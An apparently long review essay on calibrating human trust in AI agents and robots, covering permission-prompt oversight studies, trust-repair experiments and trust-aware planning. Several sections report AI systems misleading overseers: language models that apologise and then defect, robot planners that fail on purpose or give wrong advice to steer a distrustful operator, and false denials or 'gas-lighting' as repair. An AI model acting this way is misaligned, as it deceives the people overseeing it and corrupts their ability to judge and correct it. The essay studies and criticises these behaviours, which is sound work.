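Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even when approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while an automated check refused 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

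Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The attention account predicts such a decline. But about 83% of the testers who saw the command early still approved it, so repetition during the session can't be the main reason for the approvals. Some testers may have brought the habit of approving prompts from other work, and some may not have understood the command. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the early and late groups were different people. Unless the timing of the command was random, the late group may have included more people who click through prompts quickly.

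Testers had refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check let through. Refusing every command that either the testers or the check refused would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, six more than the check stopped alone. Testers might have read more closely if they had seen only the few prompts for which the check's result was uncertain, but the experiment didn't include that condition.

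Anthropic also reports that in ordinary work, its users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Most commands are harmless, so the 97% figure alone is not a sign that many people click by reflex, although the company takes it as one. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands.

The contrast with plans is more informative, though a developer may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, not because she sees any danger in it. She also has more information when she judges a plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the ways agents ask for approval and finds that plans and side-by-side file changes tell people the most, while the most common prompt, a raw command on a single line, tells them the least. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your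 Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, so a developer could read it carefully and still not know its effect.

Many users have deliberately stopped checking. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point turned off approval prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. In 80 of the 290 user reports, the user had let the agent act without asking.

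People may make these choices without trusting the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. People who skip prompts aren't careless in general, either. In a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 64% said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Perhaps these careful reviewers focus on the code because they expect to find mistakes there.

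### How far to believe the 13.6%

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own projects at risk, so a tester who assumed that nothing there could do real damage had no reason to read the prompts. People might refuse more dangerous commands on a machine they cared about. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which normally makes people more careful, and even if the 13.6% refusal rate tripled, most dangerous commands would still get through.

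Anthropic had an interest in the result. It published the experiment in an announcement that the automated check would replace most prompts by default, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. An independent replication would therefore be useful, although the vendor recorded the testers' decisions and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide to be sampling error. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to the production systems customers depend on.

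Its evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more trivial incidents in one mode, that mode would look safer even if it wasn't.

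The biggest gap is that the experiment planted only dangerous commands, so a check that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's closest figure for needless refusals comes from one customer, the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included at least one refusal, but we don't know how many of those refusals were right. The testers' sensitivity is also unclear. Their d' was about 0.8 if they approved 97% of safe commands, the rate at which users approve prompts, but about 0.2 if they approved 90%, which would mean they could hardly tell a dangerous command from a safe one.

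*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides both rates. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task needed. That gives a d' of about 1.8, close to the harbour operator's. Their result might have been better without one of the seven, a phone call to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed and may have found helpful.

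Yan's participants could have done so much better than the testers for several reasons. They read plain descriptions instead of commands, made only 18 decisions, and had just answered questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do. Their checks also kept finding violations, because more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Few people would keep an assistant that overstepped so often, so the result is a poor guide to how people would check one that rarely oversteps.

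## How trust is repaired after a failure

Sooner or later an operator will miss an error that does serious damage, or find that her teammate has broken a rule. Researchers call any event that lowers trust a trust violation. Trust repair is anything people or machines do afterwards to raise trust again, and most research on it is about what a robot should say.

Suppose the harbour operator accepts Plan A, the two aircraft fly into fog, and they lose the boat. The agent could respond in any of these ways:

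| Strategy | Example | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I sent the aircraft into fog." | Encourages forgiveness |
| Denial | "My plan was sound. The weather service must have failed." | Moves the blame elsewhere |
| Explanation | "My weather report was 40 minutes old and didn't show the fog." | Informs the operator about the cause |
| Promise | "I'll check for fog before the next launch." | Turns attention from the past to the future |
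| Compensation | "I've sent the surface vehicle to look for the boat." | Makes good part of the loss |
| Silence | The agent proposes its next plan without mentioning the boat. | Leaves later performance to restore trust |

*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) presents the effects listed for the first four as theories, not established facts. Of the six, only the explanation helps the operator much in judging the next plan. Once she knows that the agent used an old weather report, she can check the report's age next time.

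Real apologies often combine several of these. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 components of a full apology, including accepting responsibility, giving an explanation, offering to put things right and then doing it. It also describes how an apology can comfort the person harmed, restore the offender's standing and pass on information. This information lets the person harmed work out how far to trust the offender in future.

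### Why the kind of violation matters

Research on trust between people suggests that an apology repairs trust better than a denial after a failure of competence, while a denial works better after an accusation of dishonesty. In a 2004 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people played hiring managers and watched an interview with an accountant who had allegedly filed a client's taxes wrongly. They trusted the accountant more after an apology than after a denial when the accusation was ignorance of the tax code, and the reverse when it was deliberate misfiling.

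The usual explanation is that people give more weight to successes when judging competence and to lapses when judging honesty. Someone who solves a hard problem must be skilled, and a slip in simple addition doesn't change that. But someone who cheats in one exam has shown they are willing to cheat, however many others they sat honestly. Admitting fault in an apology is therefore more damaging after dishonesty than after incompetence, because it confirms that the person is willing to be dishonest.

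This reasoning applies only partly to machines. An expert's mistake may be a fluke, but software that fails in fog will probably fail in fog again until somebody changes it, so a single failure of competence can reveal a lot about how it will perform. Denials should also be less convincing when a log shows what the machine did.

Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, tested apologies and denials on 82 people, who each played a shooting game on a tablet against a small humanoid robot. Before the third of ten rounds, the robot promised not to use a power-up that would freeze the player's spaceship for 15 seconds, but then used it. With some players the robot immediately exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, and with the others it celebrated. After the round, it either apologised or denied having pressed the button.

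In the next round, the players received a power-up of their own and could use it to freeze the robot. This usually earned them fewer points, about 58 on average compared with 90 for the alternative power-up. Among players whose robot had celebrated and then denied any wrongdoing, 60% froze it, compared with 14% when the robot had said it pressed the wrong button and apologised. The rate was 29% when the robot had claimed an accident and then denied wrongdoing, and 30% when it had celebrated and then apologised. The difference between the accidental and the deliberate breach had disappeared by the time players received their second and third power-ups.

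The questionnaire at the end gave slightly different results. After an apparent accident, players who heard an apology rated their trust at 3.5 out of 7, and those who heard a denial at 2.7. After an apparently deliberate breach, the denial did slightly better than the apology, as in the accountant experiment, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The honest apology for a deliberate breach also made the broken promise clearer, and players who heard it were more convinced that the robot had lied to them (6.5 out of 7) than those who heard a denial (5.1).

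Even the highest of these trust ratings was below the middle of the scale. No group played against a robot that kept silent, so the experiment can't show whether the apology repaired any trust or the denial just did more damage. Sebo and colleagues also warn against designing robots to deny things they have done. In the accountant research, a denial that later turned out to be a lie left people less trusting than an apology would have, and an operator who can read the log may discover a false denial within minutes.

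Breaches of integrity seem to damage trust more than errors do. *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021) cites earlier work which found that such breaches reduced trust in automation more, but notes that few studies had compared the two. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) describes an online experiment that compared them. A robot repeatedly let people down during a shared task, either by performing poorly or by committing a moral violation, and responded with an apology, denial, explanation, compensation or silence. Moral violations did more damage to people's moral trust in the robot and to their willingness to work with it again. Compensation was the most effective response, increasing trust and willingness to collaborate and making people less uncomfortable.

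Unlike the other strategies, compensation gives the person something back. It may also seem more sincere. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people judged apologies to be more sincere when the apologiser gave up more to make them. But a software agent has nothing of its own to give up. If the harbour agent diverts a surface vehicle to look for the lost boat, the harbour loses the use of that vehicle, and the operator learns nothing about whether the agent will handle the next fog any better.

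### Three errors in a warehouse

Esterwood and Robert at the University of Michigan have run several experiments in a virtual warehouse. In the basic version, a robot fetches ten boxes, and the participant checks each box's serial number against the one on a screen before approving or rejecting it. The robot brings the wrong box three times and gives the same kind of repair message each time.

*Do You Still Trust Me?* (Esterwood and Robert, 2021) reports preliminary results from 164 people. Half of the eight groups worked with a human-like robot and half with a mechanical arm. In each group, the robot responded to a mistake by apologising, denying it, explaining it or promising to do better. Robots that explained got the highest ratings for integrity, and robots that promised got the highest for benevolence. Explanations appeared to help the human-like robot's integrity rating more than the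 arm's. The type of response made no detectable difference to ratings of the robot's ability.

That last result is reassuring, since the robot's ability was the same in every group. But each group had only about 20 people. Every robot also said something, so there was no silent group to compare with. The explanation was poor too, because "I see, that was the wrong serial number" identifies the error but not its cause. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about explanations that would help someone predict the next error.

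A later version of the task had 400 participants and did include a silent robot, as well as one that made no errors. Participants first rated how much they thought the robot could feel emotions and form intentions, then rated their trust before and after each error. Apologies and denials worked better on people who believed that the robot had feelings. Believing that it could form intentions made no detectable difference. The evidence on apologies is fairly weak (p = 0.03), and the researchers replaced 296 people who failed attention checks. Still, the result suggests that a repair can depend on something unrelated to the machine's performance, since the robot brought the right box 70% of the time regardless of what participants believed about its feelings.

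The two warehouse studies with repeated errors had different results on how long repair keeps working. In the 400-person study, apologies and denials still helped after the third error if people credited the robot with feelings. In *Robot* (2023), the University of Michigan School of Information reports a 240-person experiment in which none of the four spoken strategies had fully restored the robot's trustworthiness after three mistakes. Robert summed this up as "three strikes and you're out". People who have watched a robot make three mistakes have good reason to rate it lower than they did at the start, so a full recovery might have been more worrying.

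Promises are especially risky when a machine keeps failing. In *Robot Broken Promise?* (2023), Nesset, Romeo and colleagues ran an online study in which a robot's words repeatedly failed to match its movements. Trust fell significantly further when the robot broke a promise than when it gave a general apology. A promise the machine can't keep makes the next error look like a breach of integrity as well as a failure of competence. If the harbour agent still can't access current weather reports, making no promise would be better than promising to check for fog.

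### Regret in a military-style task

In *Trust Repair in Human-Agent Teams*, Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2021) separated two parts of an apology that other experiments often combine, expressing regret and explaining the failure. Participants worked with a robot in a task resembling a first-person shooter, and the robot failed to detect an approaching enemy. It then gave a message that expressed regret, explained the failure, did both or did neither. Expressing regret helped trust recover, and it helped more when the robot also gave an explanation.

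This result is slightly awkward for calibration, because regret seems to have mattered more than the explanation, even though the explanation contains information about the robot and the regret contains almost none. People may treat regret as a sign that the robot has registered the failure. That would be useful evidence if the robot expressed regret only when it had detected what went wrong, but a designer can make it say the same sentence after every failure.

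Professional training may also make people less responsive to an apology. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022) had a civilian group and a military group carry out the same simulated house search with an agent that gave wrong advice halfway through. An apology helped trust recover among the civilians but had no clear effect on the military participants. Most of the other repair experiments recruited students or online volunteers, so their results may overstate how much an apology would restore a trained crew's trust.

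### When to apologise

In 2015, Robinette and colleagues tested how the timing of a robot's attempt to repair trust affects whether it works. The robot guided people badly through a virtual building and later offered to lead them out in an emergency. It tried to repair trust either right after the mistake or when it asked people to follow it again. The attempt succeeded only when the robot made it while asking people to follow it again.

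Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI*, cite this experiment as evidence that prompt repairs work better than delayed ones, but it found the opposite. *When Robots Say No* (2025) correctly reports that fewer people followed the robot when the repair came after the violation, but uses this to support giving an explanation during the violation, even though the original result concerns repair at the next decision.

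A repair delayed until the next decision may work because people have it in mind when they decide. In the harbour, a note about out-of-date weather data would be most useful beside the next recommended plan, along with the age of the current weather report. But a reassuring message can do the most harm at that moment. An apology doesn't tell someone in a smoky corridor whether the robot's navigation has improved, and she has no time to ask.

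### A small average effect

In their 2022 review, Esterwood and Robert found 22 studies of trust repair in human-robot interaction. Apologies repaired trust in three studies, failed in two and made things worse in one. Denials and promises each worked in one study and failed in another. Explanations worked in one and failed in five. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in how serious and how obvious the failures were. In one study, explanations worked less well after more severe violations. The study where a denial worked used audio stories, while the one where it failed showed people the mistake on video, which left less room for doubt.

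*Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports on a later meta-analysis by the same two researchers, which pooled 22 studies comparing repair with no repair, covering 3,763 people. Repair raised trust, and apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was small. Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

The good average result for explanations and their five failures in the earlier review contradict each other less than they seem to, because small experiments often miss small effects. Suppose a message raises trust by a fifth of a standard deviation, which most researchers would call small. An experiment with 40 people in each group would detect that effect only about one time in seven, so researchers would usually conclude that the message didn't work, even though it helped slightly.

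An average can also hide messages that work well. The meta-analysis tested whether repair raises trust, so a vague apology that soothes people counts as a success, and an honest explanation that makes them more careful counts as a failure. The average doesn't measure whether repair led people to rely on robots at the right times.

### Forgiving a teammate and relying on it

Few of the studies measured what people did after a repair attempt. Of the 22 studies in the 2022 review, 19 measured trust in some form, which sometimes included whether people complied with the robot, but only two measured how well or how fast people did the task. The sessions were also short, so hardly anything is known about whether a repair lasts until the next day. Esterwood and Robert's 2021 warehouse study took people 15 to 25 minutes, and the game against the promise-breaking robot lasted about 13 minutes.

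Trust may recover more fully after a robot's error than after a person's. In *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (Guo, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft, participants built block structures in person with either a human-like robot or a human partner who was secretly part of the experiment. The robot or human partner gave correct guidance in the first round, made a deliberate error in the second, and then offered an apology, an explanation and a promise. Trust in the robot started lower than trust in the human partner, but it fell less and returned to its original level, while trust in the human partner didn't fully recover.

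Willingness to rely on the partner changed less steadily. For the robot, it appeared to return to its starting level, but by the end the gap between robot and human had widened again. Every participant received the same repair, and the last round went well, so some or all of the recovery may have come from seeing the partner perform correctly. Separating the effect of the repair from that of the correct performance would require some partners to complete the last round correctly without mentioning the mistake.

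### Apologies from language models

Chatbots built on language models apologise often and fluently, so their users see far more attempts to repair trust than people who work with warehouse robots. In *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), 162 people chose between apologies that a chatbot gave a fictional user in written conversations. The chatbot had got a restaurant booking time wrong, suggested careers that reflected a gender stereotype, or invented an academic reference. It then gave a bare apology, one that sympathised with the user, or one that explained the error.

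People generally preferred the explanation, but they favoured sympathy after the stereotyped advice and had no clear preference after the invented reference. They were also more willing to trust a chatbot's next answer after the booking error than after the other two failures. That seems sensible, because a time-zone mix-up has a narrow cause, whereas a chatbot that invents one reference may well invent another.

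The study measured which apology people liked, but its conversation about an invented reference shows why that isn't enough. In one version, the chatbot explains that it produces answers from patterns in its training data without checking them, then offers a new reference. Alice, the user, says it sounds right and thanks the chatbot. The new reference is real, but she hasn't checked it, and a good explanation should have made her more likely to do so.

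Human-like presentation also affects what kind of apology works. In a 193-person experiment by Kim and Song, *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust*, people invested over five rounds on the advice of an AI agent that let them down. According to Ashktorab and colleagues, a human-like agent restored trust better by taking the blame, and a machine-like one by blaming outside circumstances. The more effective apology would not always match the actual cause of the failure, so an agent designed to choose it would sometimes mislead people.

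Ufeoshi and colleagues studied whether an AI agent that apologises goes on to behave better. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Copies of the same model played each other. The researchers told them how the previous round had gone, let each decide whether to apologise, showed the messages to both copies, and asked for their next moves. They collected 8,640 records of these games from four models.

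This is how often the first agent cooperated after a round in which both players had supposedly defected:

| Model | After apologising | Without apologising |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | Too few cases |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | Too few cases |
| Mistral Large 3 | 49% | 94% |

An apology from Claude was some evidence that it would cooperate next, while an apology from Mistral was evidence that it would defect. In 30 of Mistral's games, one player had supposedly cooperated while the other defected, and neither had any information about earlier rounds. Both players apologised and then defected in all 30. GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always cooperated after apologising, but they also apologised nearly every time they had defected, so an opponent could learn little from their apologies that it couldn't have learned from their usual behaviour.

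In a second experiment, agents could compensate their opponent when they apologised by taking on some of the opponent's penalty. When only one player had defected, compensated apologies led to mutual cooperation between copies of GPT-5.5 and between copies of Gemini, but not between copies of Claude or between copies of Mistral.

No people took part in these games, and the agents hadn't made the earlier moves they apologised for. A single move in a game is also very different from a day's work on someone's files. But the results show that an apology can mean different things from different models. An operator could learn what an agent's apology means only from a record of what the agent did after earlier apologies, and she might need a new record when the developer replaces the model.

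### When repair makes calibration worse

The main objection to trust repair is that words can raise an operator's trust without making the machine more reliable. If her trust fell because she had learned something true about the machine, the repair makes her calibration worse. In the 400-person warehouse study, the researchers warn that if a robot apologises effectively but can't do the task any better, people will trust it when they shouldn't.

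The earlier harbour figures show how this could happen. Suppose losing the boat makes the operator warier, so that she accepts half as many wrong plans but makes only 81 correct decisions in 100 instead of 85. An apology that returned her to her old habits would add four correct decisions per 100. But if accepting a wrong plan does three times as much damage as rejecting a right one, the apology would also raise the total damage from about 29 units to 35. The same apology would help in one harbour and do harm in another, and the operator couldn't tell from its wording which effect it would have in hers.

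An explanation can do better because it can change when the operator is wary, not just how wary she is. Suppose the agent is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 40% in fog, and about 36 missions in every 100 are foggy, so it is right about 75% of the time overall. If she accepts every plan in clear weather and rejects every plan in fog, she will be correct about 82 times in 100 without judging any plan on its merits. Her overall trust may be no higher than it was after the accident, but it will be low in fog and high in clear weather.

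Defenders of repair can reply that trust often falls too far, as it did among the students who distrusted even a reliable camouflage-detection aid after seeing it make mistakes. If an operator's trust is clearly below a sound estimate of the teammate's reliability, telling her so is a fair correction.

A company selling an agent will tend to think that its customers trust the agent too little, and an apology costs less than a better agent. The estimate of whether an operator trusts the agent too little or too much should therefore come from records she can inspect. If they show that she trusts it too much, her trust needs to be lowered, which researchers call trust dampening.

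Repair is also justified when somebody has fixed the cause and can show it. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) includes two messages that differ in this way, although the study classes both as long explanations. In one, people are told that a smudge on the robot's cameras caused a wrong delivery and that a staff member has since cleaned the lens. In the other, they are told that a new power-saving mode made the robot shut down early and that "we're fixing it". Only the first message gives people a reason to trust the robot again right away, because the problem in the second has yet to be fixed.

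The rarer a fault was, the more evidence it takes to show that it has been fixed. If the harbour agent used to be right in only 40% of foggy missions, five good plans in a row in fog are strong evidence of improvement, because the old version would have managed that only about once in 100 tries. Five good plans show almost nothing if the agent used to fail once in 100 missions. It would then take about 300 in a row to bring the old version's chance of doing as well down to 5%. For rare faults, it is quicker to replay the conditions that caused the failure and let the operator see what the agent does now.

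Breaches of integrity are harder to test this way, because an agent may follow a rule for months only because breaking it offers no advantage. Suppose the agent has flown through the hospital's airspace to save two minutes. A month of legal routes is little evidence that it will now obey the rule if none of those missions offered a forbidden shortcut, so a replay would have to include one. Better still, the engineers could add a separate check that blocks any route through that airspace. The operator could then enter such a route herself and see whether the system rejects it.

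## Adjusting trust and autonomy during a mission

A system could detect misplaced trust during a mission and correct it before it does damage, whereas trust repair starts after something has gone wrong. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes a loop in which the system measures the operator's trust, measures how trustworthy the autonomy is in the current situation, and acts on any mismatch. It can change what it shows the operator or how it behaves.

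In the harbour, fog cuts the agent's reliability from 95% to 40%, but the operator keeps accepting its plans after barely looking at them. The loop would treat her quick acceptances as a sign of high trust, compare that trust with the agent's 40% reliability, and then warn her or ask her to plan the next route herself.

Every step of this can fail. She may be accepting quickly because she is busy, or because she has just heard from a pilot boat that the fog is lifting. The reliability figure is also hard to get, as Taylor found when applying the loop to an aircraft that flew itself in simulated dogfights. The pilot could take over at any time but had other work to do. A headset displayed a separate assessor's estimate of the aircraft's chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. This estimate was hard to compute and useful only if it was reliable. The display also depended on data from the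 autonomy's developers, who didn't all supply the same kind. And the autonomy revised its assessments several times a second, faster than a pilot could follow.

### Warning people only when trust is off

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, avoid the first problem by inferring trust from choices. They define overtrust as leaving the machine a task that the person would do better herself, and undertrust as doing a task herself that the machine would do better. Her choice shows which she thinks is better, so the system only has to work out which actually is.

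The rule ignores errors in trust that don't change whether an operator relies on the agent. If she thinks an agent is right 70% of the time when it is right 90% of the time, but would be right only 60% of the time herself, she will still rely on it. The rule's weak point is its assumption that she picks whichever option she expects to be more accurate. She may just want to finish sooner, and Okamura and Yamada suggest that later versions should also consider such benefits.

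*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* reports the first test of the rule, an experiment on overtrust. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and chose at each checkpoint whether to look for potholes themselves or leave it to the drone. The drone was right 90% of the time until a thunderstorm began after the sixth checkpoint, and 50% of the time after that. An indicator on the screen showed its reliability throughout. In most groups, participants received a warning if they relied on the drone during the storm and had also done so at either of the previous two checkpoints. Depending on the group, the warning was a red triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone or the words "This choice might not be a good idea."

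People who got no cue inspected 15% of checkpoints by hand in good weather and 22% in the later part of the storm, which was not a significant change, even though the indicator showed them that reliability had dropped. People who got the written cue inspected 63% by hand during the storm. The shares for the other cues were 37% to 42%, which were not significantly higher than with no cue.

Accuracy in the storm was 72% with the written cue and 60% without any cue. The differences in accuracy among the five groups were not statistically significant, but these two figures are close to what we would expect from how often each group inspected by hand. People were right 86% of the time when they inspected by hand, so accuracy should be about 73% for the group with the written cue, which did 63% of the work by hand, and about 58% for the group without a cue, which did 22% by hand. A larger experiment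 would probably have confirmed the gain. The results leave out 78 of the 194 volunteers, who flew the drone off course and ran out of time.

The second experiment also tested undertrust, using only the written cue. Seventy people inspected 24 checkpoints, and the weather changed after every eight. The drone was right 88% of the time in good weather and 50% in storms.

| Share of checkpoints inspected by hand | First eight | Middle eight | Last eight |
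|---|---|---|---|
| Good, storm, good: no cue | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Good, storm, good: cue | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Storm, good, storm: no cue | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Storm, good, storm: cue | 45% | 22% | 71% |

The cue again made people rely on the drone less when a storm followed good weather. The evidence that it corrects undertrust is weaker. When the first storm cleared, manual inspection fell by 23 percentage points with the cue and 14 without it. Only the drop with the cue was statistically significant, but Okamura and Yamada analysed each group separately and didn't test whether the two drops differed. Undertrust also did little harm here, since people inspecting by hand in good weather were right 83% of the time in a preliminary test. People who had already been through one storm responded to the second without any cue, so the cue may mostly speed up what people would learn from experience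 anyway.

A cue could do more for an operator who has stopped using the machine altogether, by prompting her to try it again.

The experimenters had set the drone's reliability themselves, so the system always had the information it needed to decide when to warn people. The harbour agent might lack that information. Without a report of the fog, it would not warn the operator when she accepted a bad plan, and when she sensibly planned a route by hand, it would treat this as undertrust and urge her to reconsider.

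A cue can also push people towards accepting advice regardless of its quality. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that very high or very low trust in an AI assistant biased people's next decision about whether to rely on it. It proposes that the assistant should adapt, for instance by giving more supporting information for its recommendation when trust is low. If the assistant gives only supporting information, the effect may be like that of the bold frame in the harbour, leading people to accept bad plans along with good ones.

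### Planning with trust as a hidden state

A robot can also choose its actions partly for their effect on trust. In Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a robot arm and a person clear a table holding three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or steps in and moves the object herself. The team scores points for each object:

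| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot drops it | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot can't observe trust, so it estimates the probability of each trust level from 1 to 7 and updates these estimates as the work goes on. For example, if the person lets it take the glass, it raises the probability that trust is high. The robot plans several moves ahead using a partially observable Markov decision process. It may therefore choose an action because it earns points now, or because it reveals or changes the person's trust and so earns more points later.

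Suppose the robot never drops anything and has to decide whether to start with the glass. In the model, the person is more likely to let it continue the more points she expects from doing so:

chance of letting it continue = 1 / (1 + e^(−expected points))

If she thinks the robot has a 70% chance of managing the glass, she expects (0.7 × 3) − (0.3 × 9) = −0.6 points, and lets it continue 35% of the time. Starting with the glass is then worth about 1.1 points to the team. If watching the robot move the bottles first raised her estimate to 85%, she would expect 1.2 points and let it continue 77% of the time, which makes the glass worth about 2.3 points. Starting with the bottles costs almost nothing, because dropping one carries no penalty. She would let the robot take a bottle about two times in three at either level of confidence. (The 70% and 85% are invented, but the points and the formula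 are from the paper.)

The planner did start with the bottles and leave the glass until last. Chen and colleagues compared it with a robot that ignored trust and took the most valuable object first. Among 201 people who watched videos online, people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass when the robot used the planner. Among 20 people working with a real arm, the reductions were 100% and 71%. Teams with the planner also scored significantly more points.

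Average trust was about the same with both robots, so the planner apparently gained by reaching for the glass when trust was highest. A robot with a fixed rule to start with the easy objects might have done just as well without estimating trust, but the experiments didn't include one. Adding trust to the model that predicted when people would step in improved its fit to the data only slightly and required at least three more parameters.

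In one simulation, the robot would drop the glass in 90% of attempts, so the team did better if the person stepped in. The robot first reached for the can to test the simulated person's trust. If she let it continue, it dropped the bottles on purpose so that she would trust it less and rescue the glass. An attempt at the glass lost 7.8 points on average, while the three bottles were worth 0.9 points in total in this version. Dropping them therefore raised the team's expected score if it made her at least 12 percentage points more likely to step in. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this planner averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one designed to maximize trust.

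Chen and colleagues did not test deliberate failure on people. Such a failure protects the glass by misleading the person into thinking the robot can't hold a bottle. The arm in the study could not speak, but a system with a screen could instead display a warning that it will probably drop the glass.

### When a system games its operator's trust

Deliberate failure also undermines the model used to recommend it. Chen and colleagues assume that people don't expect a robot to deceive them, so a failure lowers their trust. If operators learned that some failures were staged, they would have reason to discount the real ones.

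Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that scans 15 sites for threats and advises a person whether to wear heavy protective gear at each. If the planner assumes that a distrustful person will do the opposite of what the robot says, it can get her to do the right thing by recommending the wrong one. Each piece of bad advice lowers her trust and makes her more predictable, so very low trust becomes about as useful to the planner as very high trust.

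When the simulated person really was that contrary, the manipulated team did well. With an accurate robot, it lost an average of 768 points to injuries and delays if trust started low, and 798 if trust started high. The mission score alone would not have revealed the manipulation. But if the person ignored the advice and used her own judgement, the same planner lost 809 points, while a planner built on the correct assumption that she would do this lost 711 and didn't manipulate her at all.

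To discourage manipulation, Guo and colleagues gave the planner a bonus whenever its advice was right. This stopped most of the manipulation, but the bonus shrank from about 30 points at the first site to almost nothing at the last, where the planner still recommended the wrong thing to a distrustful person. The bonus barely increased losses if trust started high. If trust started low and the person was contrary, average losses rose from 768 to 833.

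A rule that the advice must always match the robot's own estimate would close that gap. Compliance would be easy to audit if the software logged the estimate and the advice separately. But the rule wouldn't prevent subtler influence, such as choosing which true facts to display or which jobs to do first.

A robot's influence over its operator isn't always harmful. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) shows that a robot can exploit people's assumption that its actions are the best ones for its goal. In the paper's user study, this made the robot more communicative and people more involved. The risk of harm is greater when the robot's goal differs from the operator's, or when she doesn't know what the robot's goal is.

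### Trust dampening

Even an honest system may need to lower an operator's trust in it. *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) suggests this "trust dampening" when, for example, a machine has made a lucky guess or a mistake that nobody noticed. The machine can warn that it may do badly in the current conditions, express less confidence, state its limits or ask for help. Designers can also show people its record and what its failures look like. De Visser and colleagues think dampening may be needed most when people first meet a machine, because they often expect too much of it.

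Warnings can be sorted the way signal detection sorts advice. A warning followed by a failure is a hit, which the operator can recall when the failure comes. A failure without a warning is a miss, which leaves the machine to repair trust afterwards. A warning with no failure is a false alarm. It may usefully make the operator pay more attention, but too many could lead her to trust the machine less than she should.

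False alarms are hard to avoid when an agent rarely makes bad plans. Suppose the harbour agent warns about 80% of its bad plans and 5% of its good ones. If one plan in 100 is bad in clear weather, only about one warning in seven will be right. In fog, when 60% of plans are bad, 96% of warnings will be right. It would therefore make sense for the agent to warn freely in fog and sparingly in clear weather.

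The paper doesn't test this theory. The written cue in the drone task is some evidence that a warning can reduce reliance, although that cue didn't include a reason. De Visser and colleagues also assume that everyone involved is sincere and means well. That assumption matters because their list of ways to repair trust includes "gas-lighting", or stating that no error occurred.

### Enough trust for the task

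Webb and Hunt argue that a team needs only enough trust for the task at hand, not as much as possible, and they call this satisficing trust. The amount needed changes during a mission, so a robot that was trusted enough ten minutes ago may not be now, even if nothing has gone wrong. When trust falls short, the team can try to raise it, or can give a person more control so that less trust is required. Changing how much a robot decides for itself is known as variable autonomy.

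Webb and Hunt take their examples from search and rescue and similar work. A slow rover mapping an empty building can run on full autonomy if its team trusts it. An unreliable drone flying near civilians should have less autonomy, whether a person takes over or the drone hands back control. A robot watching a target building may come across a civilian who needs help to evacuate. Webb and Hunt want the robot to let a human teammate choose between the mission and the civilian, because they think people should stay responsible for such value judgements.

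A rough calculation shows how much the requirement can vary. If we ignore the person's own mistakes, autonomy is worthwhile when

chance of an error × damage from an error < cost of a person taking control

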